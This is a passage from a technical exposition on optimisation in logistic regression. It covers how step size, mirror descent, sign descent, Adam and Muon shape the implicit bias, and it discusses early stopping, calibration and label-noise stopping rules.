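The first weight swings back and forth because each step overcorrects whichever example is currently misclassified. The second weight only grows, since both kinds of example push it up. Eventually it is large enough that swings in either direction no longer cause misclassification, and the oscillation stops. By step 15 the optimisation time is 480 and the norm is 44. Small steps would reach a norm of only about 14 in the same optimisation time.

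Larger constant step sizes do not change the long-run limit. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that with any constant step size η the logistic loss falls at least as fast as a constant over t, and the direction of w converges to the max-margin direction at a rate of 1/ln t. They assume that the data are separable, that the inputs have norm at most 1, and that the support vectors span the same space as the whole training set and all have positive coefficients in the hard-margin solution. The part of w orthogonal to the max-margin direction converges to a point that does not depend on η. On the toy data, the first weight tends to −ln(2)/3, or about −0.23, for every step size. But the constants in these bounds grow exponentially with η, so the theorem gives little information about finite training times.

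The result depends on the logistic loss, whose slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, whereas the slope of the exponential loss is unbounded. For two examples with yx equal to (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), Wu, Braverman and Lee prove that gradient descent on the summed exponential loss diverges if γ is below 1/4, η is at least 4, the first weight starts between 0 and 2, and the second starts with a magnitude of at least 1. The loss goes to infinity and the second weight changes sign at every step.

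**How much faster large steps are.** The 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues shows that the loss decreases at every step once it has fallen to 1/η or below. This happens after at most about 60·max(η, n)/γ² steps, where n is the number of examples and η is not very small. From then on the loss falls roughly like 1/(γ²ηt). A larger η lengthens the first phase and speeds up the second, and η = γ²T/120 balances them for a budget of T steps. The final loss is then at most

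480 ln²(γ⁴T²)/(γ⁴T²),

provided that T is at least 120n/γ² (for three or more examples). They also construct a data set on which the loss after t steps stays above a constant over t for every constant step size that avoids oscillation.

Because of its constants, the new bound improves on the comparator inequality only after many steps. For γ = 0.1 and a million steps, the new bound is 0.0016, while the comparator inequality with η = 4 gives 0.0014. At 100 million steps, the new bound is 0.0000004 and the comparator inequality gives 0.00003. The upper limit on the length of the oscillation is also loose. For the toy run above, with the inputs rescaled to norm at most 1, the limit is more than 700,000 steps, but the oscillation lasted about 15.

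Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, combine large steps with division by the loss. They prove that after 1/γ² steps, the average of all iterates so far has a loss of at most e^(−γ²η/4). Since η can be as large as we like, the number of steps no longer depends on the target loss. The table shows the orders they compare for γ = 0.1 and a target loss of one in a million, without constants and logarithmic factors.

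| Step sizes | Order of the number of steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small, constant | 1/(γ²ε) | 100,000,000 |
| Large, constant (ε below order 1/n) | 1/(γ²√ε) | 100,000 |
| Small, divided by the loss | ln(1/ε)/γ² | 1,400 |
| Large, divided by the loss | 1/γ² | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that no method that uses only gradients of the training loss can find a separating vector in fewer than order 1/γ² steps on every data set with margin γ. This is compatible with a known bound for gradient descent with momentum, which is about 50 steps for the same target and 1,000 examples, because that bound grows with the number of examples n. On the hard data sets, n must therefore grow almost exponentially in 1/γ².

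The large steps behind this speed prevent early stopping from selecting a predictor of moderate norm, because the first step passes every such norm. To guarantee a loss of one in a million after 100 steps, the theorem requires η of about 5,500. The first step then gives w a norm of at least 550, and the averaged iterate after 100 steps has a norm of at least 27,000. Under the exponential loss, a vector of norm 138 in the max-margin direction would reach the same target.

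### Where the comparator inequality breaks

The proof of the comparator inequality uses the limit η ≤ 1/β twice. A gradient step of at most that size lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖², which cancels the squared length of the step in the distance calculation. The end of the proof then replaces each earlier loss with the final one, which is valid because the loss never rises. Between 1/β and 2/β the loss still falls, but possibly by less than (η/2)‖∇L‖², so the cancellation can fail. Above 2/β the loss can rise, so the replacement can fail too.

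On separable data, the 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues repairs the first step by splitting the comparator into u = u₁ + u₂. The vector u₂ points in the max-margin direction and has length η/(2γ). Every example has a margin of at least γ in that direction, so the slope of the loss along u₂ is steep enough to cancel the squared step, whatever η is. The result is

(average loss over the first t iterates) + ‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) ≤ L(u₁) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

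This inequality bounds the average loss instead of the latest one, and its comparator is longer by η/(2γ). With u₁ of length ln(γ²ηt)/γ in the max-margin direction, it gives

‖w_t‖ ≤ (2 ln(γ²ηt) + η + √2)/γ.

The extra term η/γ is harmless for a moderate η, but it dominates when η grows in proportion to the step budget. The paper leaves open whether the predictors then have a good margin.

The rule λ = 1/(ηt) fails for large steps. After one step with η = 100 on the single example, w is 50, while the ridge solution with λ = 0.01 is 3.4. The theorem from the earlier section limits the ratio between the two norms to 3.4 for small steps, but here the ratio is 15. It stays above 3.4 for more than 300,000 further steps, because w hardly moves and the ridge norm grows slowly.

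A weaker match between early stopping and a norm penalty holds once the oscillation ends. If the loss at some step s is at most 1/η, the curvature along the rest of the run is at most 1/η too, so the original proof applies with w_s as the starting point. The remaining training acts like a penalty of strength 1/(η(t − s)) on the distance from w_s. Early stopping can limit how far the predictor moves after step s, but its norm at step s is a result of the oscillation.

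### Large steps when the classes overlap

The convergence results for large steps need separable data. Wu, Braverman and Lee cite work by Liu and colleagues showing that gradient descent diverges on non-separable data if the step size is large enough. For a single input x = 1 with a quarter of its labels wrong, the loss is minimised at w = ln 3, or about 1.10, where its curvature is 3/16. Gradient descent settles there only if η is below about 10.7. With η = 20, the first five steps take w to 5.0, 0.13, 4.5, −0.3 and 6.2. The bounded slope of the logistic loss keeps w from growing without limit, but stopping early now returns an arbitrary point of the oscillation.

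On overlapping data, dividing the gradient by the loss is safer than dividing it by its own length, because the loss has a positive minimum. On the overlapping five-point set the loss never falls below 0.361, so the factor that Zhang and colleagues use for the logistic loss, 1/(1 − e^(−L)), never exceeds 3.3, and the method behaves like gradient descent with a somewhat larger step. If the gradient is divided by its length instead, every step has length η, even next to the minimiser.

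### Mirror descent

Gradient descent measures the length of each move with the Euclidean norm. Mirror descent replaces half the squared distance with a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function φ and its tangent:

D(u, v) = φ(u) − φ(v) − ∇φ(v)·(u − v).

With φ(u) = ½‖u‖² this is ½‖u − v‖². Paik and colleagues prove that, for every comparator u,

L(w_t) + D(u, w_t)/(ηt) ≤ L(u) + D(u, w₀)/(ηt).

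The loss must be convex and β-smooth with respect to some norm, φ must be α-strongly convex in the same norm, and η must be at most α/β. Under these conditions the rule λ = 1/(ηt) still holds, but the matching penalty is the divergence from the starting point.

The standard example is exponentiated gradient descent, which keeps the weights positive and summing to 1. Each step multiplies every weight by e^(−η times the slope of the loss in that weight), then rescales the weights to restore the sum. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the weights start equal, a short run keeps them spread evenly, and a longer run lets them concentrate on a few features. For the logistic loss with all features between −1 and 1, step sizes up to 4 qualify.

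Exponentiated gradient descent matches its penalised counterpart less closely than gradient descent matches ridge. For gradient descent, the two penalty strengths that enclose the early-stopped predictor differ by a factor of 4. For exponentiated gradient descent with d features, the general argument gives a factor of 2d + 2, or 2,002 for 1,000 features. Paik and colleagues reduce this to order ln d with a penalty on the sum of absolute deviations from equal weights, provided that training has moved the weights a fixed distance from the start. In their simulations, the match is closer than either bound guarantees. Exponentiated gradient descent has a statistical advantage. With typical feature sizes of 1, its excess risk is of order √(ln d/n), compared with √(d/n) for gradient descent, ignoring the size limit on the comparator.

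### Steepest descent in other norms

Steepest descent chooses, among all moves of length 1 in a given norm, the one that lowers the loss fastest, and multiplies it by the step size η. The Euclidean norm gives normalised gradient descent. The max norm (the largest absolute entry) gives sign descent, where every weight moves by η. For weights arranged in a matrix, the spectral norm (the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector) gives an idealised form of the optimiser Muon.

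If the predictor starts at zero, its norm, in the norm that defines the method, is at most the sum of the step sizes, by the triangle inequality. Stopping early therefore limits that norm.

For the input (2, 1) with label +1, gradient descent moves along (2, 1), while sign descent moves along (1, 1), which is 18 degrees away. Sign descent takes this direction because, under a limit on the largest weight, making both weights equally large gives the largest margin.

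Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, restate a known result for full-batch training, where every step uses all the examples. On separable data with the cross-entropy loss, the margin under steepest descent in any entry-wise or Schatten p-norm (a norm of the matrix's singular values) approaches its maximum, measured in that same norm. The step sizes must decrease to zero and have an infinite sum. If they fall like 1/√t, the gap to the maximum margin is of order (ln t + n)/√t. If they fall like 1/t, the gap shrinks more slowly, at order n/ln t.

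This result can fail when each step uses only part of the data. Li and colleagues give a dataset of two examples, (1, −c) in class 1 and (c, −1) in class 2, with c between 0 and 1. Sign descent without momentum, using one example at a time in random order, never classifies both correctly, whatever the step sizes.

Momentum, which averages recent gradients, restores an approximate guarantee. With m batches per pass through the data and a momentum coefficient β₁, the margin converges to at least

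γ − 2(1 − β₁)m(m² − 1)R,

where R bounds the sum of absolute features of each input, provided that this expression is positive. The condition is severe. For m = 10 and β₁ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 19.8R, and γ can never exceed 2R. Yet with exactly these settings, normalised gradient descent came close to the max-margin solution in their simulation with 200 examples, so the theorem is much more pessimistic than the experiment. A variance-reduction method that corrects each batch with a stored full gradient recovers the full margin for every batch size, though with a slower guaranteed rate.

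### Adam

Adam divides the recent average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size plus a small stability constant ε. When the gradients are much larger than ε, the ratio is close to ±1 and Adam behaves like sign descent. When they are much smaller, the denominator is about ε, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with step size η/ε. On separable data the gradients shrink to zero, so a run with ε > 0 passes from the first regime to the second.

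*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* works out when this happens. The theorems cover full-batch Adam with bias correction, the logistic loss, momentum coefficients with β₁ ≤ β₂, and step sizes proportional to t^(−a) with a above 1/3 and at most 1. For a below 1 and small ε, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order (ln(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)). At that point the predictor still nearly maximises the max-norm margin. The number of steps needed to get within a fixed distance of the largest Euclidean margin, closer than any max-norm solution comes, is a power of 1/ε. When a = 1, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps that is a power of 1/ε, and getting that close to the largest Euclidean margin takes a number of steps exponential in such a power.

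The input (2, 1) shows how long the delay can be. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the default in the PyTorch library, and no momentum, sign-like steps raise both weights together until the gradient is about ε. This happens near w = (6.1, 6.1), when the step sizes add up to about 6. The weights then grow along (2, 1), but only logarithmically. The step sizes must add up to roughly 50 million before w has turned halfway from (1, 1) to (2, 1).

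In the paper's simulations, with 64 examples and 128 features, over 83% of the difference between the Euclidean margins of the two solutions remained at the smallest ε, even after the updates had become strongly gradient-like. Few runs would train long enough to reach the Euclidean limit, so stopping Adam will usually limit the largest weight. The paper proves that, over a stretch of training, the largest weight grows by at most the sum of the step sizes plus a term of order η·ln(1/ε), where η is the first step size in that stretch.

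### Muon

Muon updates a weight matrix using an orthogonalised gradient, in which all the singular values (the matrix's stretching factors) have been set to 1. With exact orthogonalisation, it maximises the spectral-norm margin. In practice, Muon divides the gradient by its Euclidean norm plus a constant ε of 10⁻⁷, then approximates the orthogonalisation with, by default, five rounds of a polynomial formula called Newton–Schulz iteration.

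*From Spectral to Frobenius* proves that these two approximations together change the limit. With a fixed number of iterations and a fixed ε > 0, practical Muon converges to the direction with the largest Frobenius margin, where the Frobenius norm is the Euclidean norm of all the matrix entries. This happens because, as with Adam, the update is nearly a multiple of the gradient when the gradient is much smaller than ε.

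The theorem applies to separable two-class data and sufficiently small constant steps. For the logistic loss without momentum, the step size η may be at most 4ε/(R²u), where R is the largest Frobenius norm of an input and u is the largest factor by which the polynomial magnifies a singular value. The default polynomial magnifies tiny values about 485 times in five iterations, so with R = 1 the limit on η is below 10⁻⁹. In the paper's single-example experiment, the weights still approached the Frobenius direction with η = 0.05, so the condition is probably not necessary.

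The paper also finds exceptions in both directions:

- **No stability constant.** With ε = 0 and a fixed number of iterations, the limit can be neither solution. For the input diag(2, 1), the Frobenius solution has diagonal entries in the ratio 2 and the spectral solution in the ratio 1. Five iterations of the default polynomial give a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75.
- **More iterations over time.** With a cubic polynomial, the exponential loss and step sizes proportional to 1/t, the spectral limit returns if the number of iterations grows like 4.9 ln t. This would mean 69 iterations per step after a million steps. The initial step size must also be small enough for the data.

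For a stopped run, the early regime matters more. With the cubic polynomial, no update has a spectral norm above η, so the spectral norm of the weights is at most the sum of the step sizes, however long training lasts. For each optimiser started from zero, the table lists the quantity that stopping limits and the margin that the optimiser eventually maximises on separable data.

| Optimiser | What a stopped run limits | Margin in the limit |
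|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η at most 1/β | Euclidean norm, of order ln(ηt)/γ at late times | Euclidean |
| Normalised gradient descent | Euclidean norm, at most ηt | Euclidean |
| Gradient descent, large η | Euclidean norm, but only down to the level that the oscillation leaves | Euclidean |
| Exponentiated gradient descent | Divergence from equal weights | None, since the weights stay bounded |
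| Sign descent, Adam with ε = 0 | Largest weight | Max-norm |
| Adam with ε > 0 | Largest weight until long after the gradients fall below ε | Euclidean |
| Muon, exact | Spectral norm | Spectral |
| Muon, cubic polynomial, fixed iterations, ε > 0 | Spectral norm | Frobenius |

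## Choosing when to stop in practice

A common rule is to stop when the loss on held-out validation data starts to rise. Soudry and colleagues advise against this because the rise may reflect only a longer weight vector, and they recommend watching the validation error instead. The results on noisy labels, where a long run also turns the predictor in a worse direction, seem to support the opposite advice. Which advice applies depends on whether the user needs classes or probabilities, and on how noisy the labels are.

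### Why the validation loss rises

The growth formula w = ŵ ln t + ρ(t) implies that the loss grows without bound on any validation example that the max-margin direction ŵ misclassifies. Let x be such an example with label y, so that y(ŵ·x) = −a for some a > 0. Its margin is m = y(w·x) = −a ln t + y(ρ(t)·x). The logistic loss always exceeds −m, so the loss on x is at least a ln t minus a term that grows no faster than ln ln t.

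One such example makes the average validation loss grow without limit. On the separable five-point set, where ŵ = (2, 0), a validation example (−0.25, 1) with label +1 has a = 0.5. Its loss rises from 2.3 after 1,000 steps to 5.7 after 1,000,000. In a validation set of 100 examples, this increase alone raises the average loss by 0.034, although the predicted classes hardly change.

Soudry and colleagues illustrated the effect with the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from the first section. These are their figures:

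| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Among these six epochs, the validation loss is lowest at epoch 50, where the error is highest. The table gives much stronger evidence for training to epoch 400 than for continuing to epoch 4,000. The last 3,600 epochs lower the error by only 0.2 points, and on 10,000 images chance alone moves an error rate of 9% by about 0.3 points.

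The norm of the last layer also explains only part of the rise in loss. If all of the loss came from misclassified images, their average loss would be 4.2 at epoch 50 and 13.3 at epoch 4,000, which is 3.2 times as high, while the norm only doubled. The other layers changed too, and the images that the network still misclassified late in training were probably the hardest ones.

### What rescaling can and cannot repair

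*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier's expected loss into two parts. The refinement error is the loss that remains after replacing each predicted probability with the best correction based on that probability alone. The calibration error is the loss that this correction removes.

For a linear predictor, they calculate both parts in the mixture model from the section on noisy labels, with centres μ and −μ but no flipped labels. Let w* now stand for the weight vector that gives the true probabilities, which is 2μ if the noise has variance 1 in every direction. A predictor at an angle θ to w* is calibrated exactly when

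‖w‖ = ‖w*‖ cos θ.

The best norm therefore depends on the predictor's direction. A predictor whose direction differs slightly from that of w* should be less confident than w*, and one at a right angle to w* should give every input a probability of one half. The refinement error and the zero-one error depend only on θ.

If ‖w*‖ = 2, a predictor with norm 5 that points 30 degrees away from w* has an expected loss of 0.62. Shortening it to the calibrated norm of 1.73 lowers the loss to 0.42, compared with 0.36 for w*. This removes about three quarters of the excess loss but leaves the error at 19.3%, compared with 15.9% for w*.

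**Temperature scaling** finds the right length from validation data, without knowledge of w*. It multiplies every score by the β that minimises the average of

ln(1 + e^(−βm))

over the validation set. This average is a convex function of β, so Berta and colleagues find the point where its slope is zero by repeatedly halving an interval. Thirty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of a billion, and each one uses only the stored values of m.

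A single β can't correct every kind of miscalibration. When labels flip at random, for example, no β makes the logistic formula match the true probabilities far from the boundary. Unbalanced classes also require a constant term in the score. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes a temperature that depends on how confident a prediction is compared with the others, because a single temperature can leave some of a neural network's predictions overconfident and others underconfident.

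*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li, 2025) proves that, for linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs, mixing the predictor with a coin flip gives calibrated probabilities when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. The weight of the coin flip depends on the angle between the predictor and w*. Li also gives conditions under which Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and a constant, reaches the same solution.

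Calibration on the training set is a poor guide to calibration on new data. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that networks trained with Muon had unusually large training margins and almost no calibration error on the training set, but were severely overconfident on test data. It also found that calibration error rises and falls with the curvature of the loss during training, so calibration at one epoch is a poor predictor of calibration at later ones.

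### Choosing the epoch after rescaling

Since rescaling can correct the norm later, the stopping time only has to select a good direction. Berta and colleagues therefore fit β after every epoch and keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after rescaling. The validation error does not depend on the norm either, but it is a coarser measure because it uses only the sign of each example's score, while the rescaled loss also uses the score's size. With 1,000 validation examples and an error of 10%, the standard error of the estimate is about one percentage point.

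The experiments tested the rule on two types of image network, with three data sets and ten runs on each. Rescaling the network chosen by ordinary validation loss lowered the test loss, and choosing the epoch by rescaled loss lowered it further. Choosing by accuracy gave less consistent results. Further experiments used 196 tabular data sets, whose examples are rows of mixed numerical and categorical features. The rule helped on most of those with at least 10,000 examples, but the results were less clear on small or easy ones. Fitting β can overfit a small validation set, which is also used to choose the epoch.

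Calibration error and refinement error are also minimised at different penalty strengths λ in ridge-penalised logistic regression. Berta and colleagues show this theoretically by calculating both errors for every λ as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. With half as many features as examples and a lowest attainable error of 10%, choosing λ by refinement error and then rescaling gives a loss 2% lower than choosing λ by the loss itself. In other settings the reduction reaches 25%.

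Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the features. If most features are about equally informative, calibration error is usually lowest at a stronger penalty than refinement error, so stopping at the minimum of the ordinary loss is too early to get the best direction. If a few informative features are mixed with many poor ones, the order is reversed and stopping there is too late. A rising validation loss therefore doesn't show whether the direction is still improving.

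### When the labels are noisy

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, trained networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 images with three sets of labels, in which human annotators had mislabelled about 0%, 17% and 40% of the images. The test loss deteriorated more than the test error, and the gap widened with more noise. In the noisiest set, the best temperature rose with the number of epochs, as it would for a linear predictor with a growing norm. But the error also rose after about epoch 5, and rescaling cannot undo that, so for a single network the noisy-label theory is the better guide here.

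The best stopping epoch for a single network may be much too early for an average, because averaging changes the predictor's direction as well as its norm. When Ranjan and colleagues averaged the weights from successive epochs and then combined eight such networks, the lowest error came at about epoch 60.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, show that label noise alone does not determine whether early stopping helps. They trained models to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, 1,400 of which were cars with random labels. Small networks and models with fixed features became worse at the task as they fitted the cars. Large, deep networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every random label.

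Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyse the same question exactly for a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between inputs, trained with squared error. When examples and features grow in proportion, the kernel behaves like a linear predictor with an extra term that can fit each training label separately. This term affects the error on new inputs in the same way as a ridge penalty. If this built-in penalty is too weak, early stopping lowers the error. If it is too strong, the error falls until the end of training but stays higher than with a better kernel. At the boundary between these cases, training to interpolation gives the lowest error over all these kernels and stopping times. They leave open how deep networks acquire a similar property. A plain linear predictor has no such extra term unless its features supply one.

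A validation set with noisy labels can still rank two-class predictors. If each label flips with probability p < 1/2, independently of the input, a predictor with error q on clean labels has error p + (1 − 2p)q on the noisy ones, so the order of the predictors stays the same. But with 40% flips, the differences in error shrink to a fifth, and detecting them takes about 25 times as many validation examples.

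*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compares three stopping rules for small neural networks with many classes. One uses 1,000 noisy validation labels. Another, Label Wave, needs no validation set and instead tracks changes in the network's training-set predictions between epochs. The third stops at the peak of a complexity measure. With up to 40% noise, the complexity rule lost 0.2 to 0.4 points of accuracy compared with the best epoch, about the same as the others. At 60% and 80% noise, it lost up to 60 points, while the other two lost a few points at most. On clean data, the complexity rule stopped too early and lost 1.9 points.

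### What each method costs

A single run of gradient descent passes through every stopping time up to its last step, and not every step needs to be tested. On the one-example data, stopping 10% later never raised the norm by more than about 10%, so it is enough to check the validation set each time the number of steps has grown by 10%. This takes fewer than 150 checks between step 1 and step 1,000,000.

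A ridge penalty needs a separate solution for each λ. The penalised loss has a curvature of at least λ in every direction, so each gradient step multiplies the distance to the ridge solution by at most 1 − ηλ. For the matching strength λ = 1/(ηt), reducing this distance to 1% of its starting value can take 4.6t steps, while the early-stopped run takes t. Solving for a grid of λ values, each half the previous one, down to this strength can therefore take about nine times as many steps as the single run. Starting each solution from the previous one reduces the number of steps. Newton's method needs far fewer steps, but with d features each one takes about as much computation as d gradient steps.

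Ridge is more attractive when the best predictor has a large norm. On the one-example data, plain gradient descent with η = 1 needs 485 million steps to reach a norm of 20, but a Newton solver can reach the corresponding ridge solution directly. The ridge solution also does not depend on the step size or the starting point.

| Method | Can it choose the direction? | Can it correct the norm? | Main cost |
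|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on validation loss | Partly, as a compromise with the norm | Partly | One run |
| Stop on validation error | Yes, but coarsely | No | One run |
| Tune a ridge penalty on validation loss | Partly, as a compromise with the norm | Partly | One solution for each λ |
| Train long, then rescale | No | Yes | One long run and one fit of β |
| Stop on rescaled validation loss | Yes | Yes | One run and a fit of β at each check |

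"Yes" in the second column means that the stopping rule selects a direction from those on the training path. If all of these directions are poor, no stopping rule helps.

### Rules that need no validation set

The stopping times in the theorems for noisy labels depend on the unknown w*. Buna and colleagues describe theirs as an existence result, not a ready-to-use algorithm. By contrast, least squares has stopping rules that use only the data and perhaps the noise level.

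The best known of these rules is the discrepancy principle, which stops when the average squared error on the training set has fallen to about the variance of the label noise. If that variance is 1, the true function has a training error of about 1, so a fit with an error of 0.5 has fitted some of the noise. The rule requires knowing the noise variance but not the smoothness of the true function. *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms* (2020) studies the rule for a family of kernel methods and notes that an estimate of the variance can replace the true value. *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (2026) extends it to stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size.

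*Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013) gives another rule, which calculates the stopping time from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training inputs. For several kinds of kernel, the rule's error shrinks at the best possible rate as the training set grows. In simulations, the rule compared well with stopping on held-out data.

Some forms of cross-validation can also estimate the error along the path. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a run trained without it, converges to the true prediction error at all stopping times. Generalised cross-validation, which needs less computation, does not, even when the linear model is correct and its features are equally scaled.

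These rules do not carry over directly to the logistic loss. The stopping rule of Wu and colleagues for a finite ‖w*‖ resembles the discrepancy principle, since it stops when the training loss has fallen to that of w*. For least squares, the noise variance alone gives this target. For logistic regression, the target is the average uncertainty of the labels, which depends on the probabilities that training is meant to find. Shortcuts that need an exact formula for the gradient descent path also fail, because no such formula exists for the logistic loss. Buna and colleagues add that regression uses the same loss for training and testing, while a classifier is trained on the logistic loss when the goal is usually to minimise the zero-one error.

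Han and Xu (2024), in *Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization*, estimate the error on new data at every step from the training set alone, and their theory covers logistic regression. A training example's score w·x is more favourable than a new input's because the example's own gradient has moved w towards fitting it. After the first step from zero with n examples, this shifts the score by η‖x‖²/(2n) towards the example's own label. Han and Xu remove the shift by adding to each score a weighted sum of the slopes of that example's loss at all earlier steps, with weights estimated from the data. They then average the chosen loss over the corrected scores and can stop at the step where this average is lowest.

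The theory assumes independent features with mean zero and similar numbers of examples and features. The method uses a table of t² weights for t steps, or a million for 1,000 steps, so it suits short runs better than the long ones that small steps require.

*A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) instead proposes stopping where an upper bound on the expected loss is lowest. Its tests include small networks that separate two handwritten digits. In one example, the bound was 0.2138 at the chosen time, only 6% below its value of 0.2274 at the end of training. As with the earlier guarantees, the bound and the expected loss may reach their minimums at different times.
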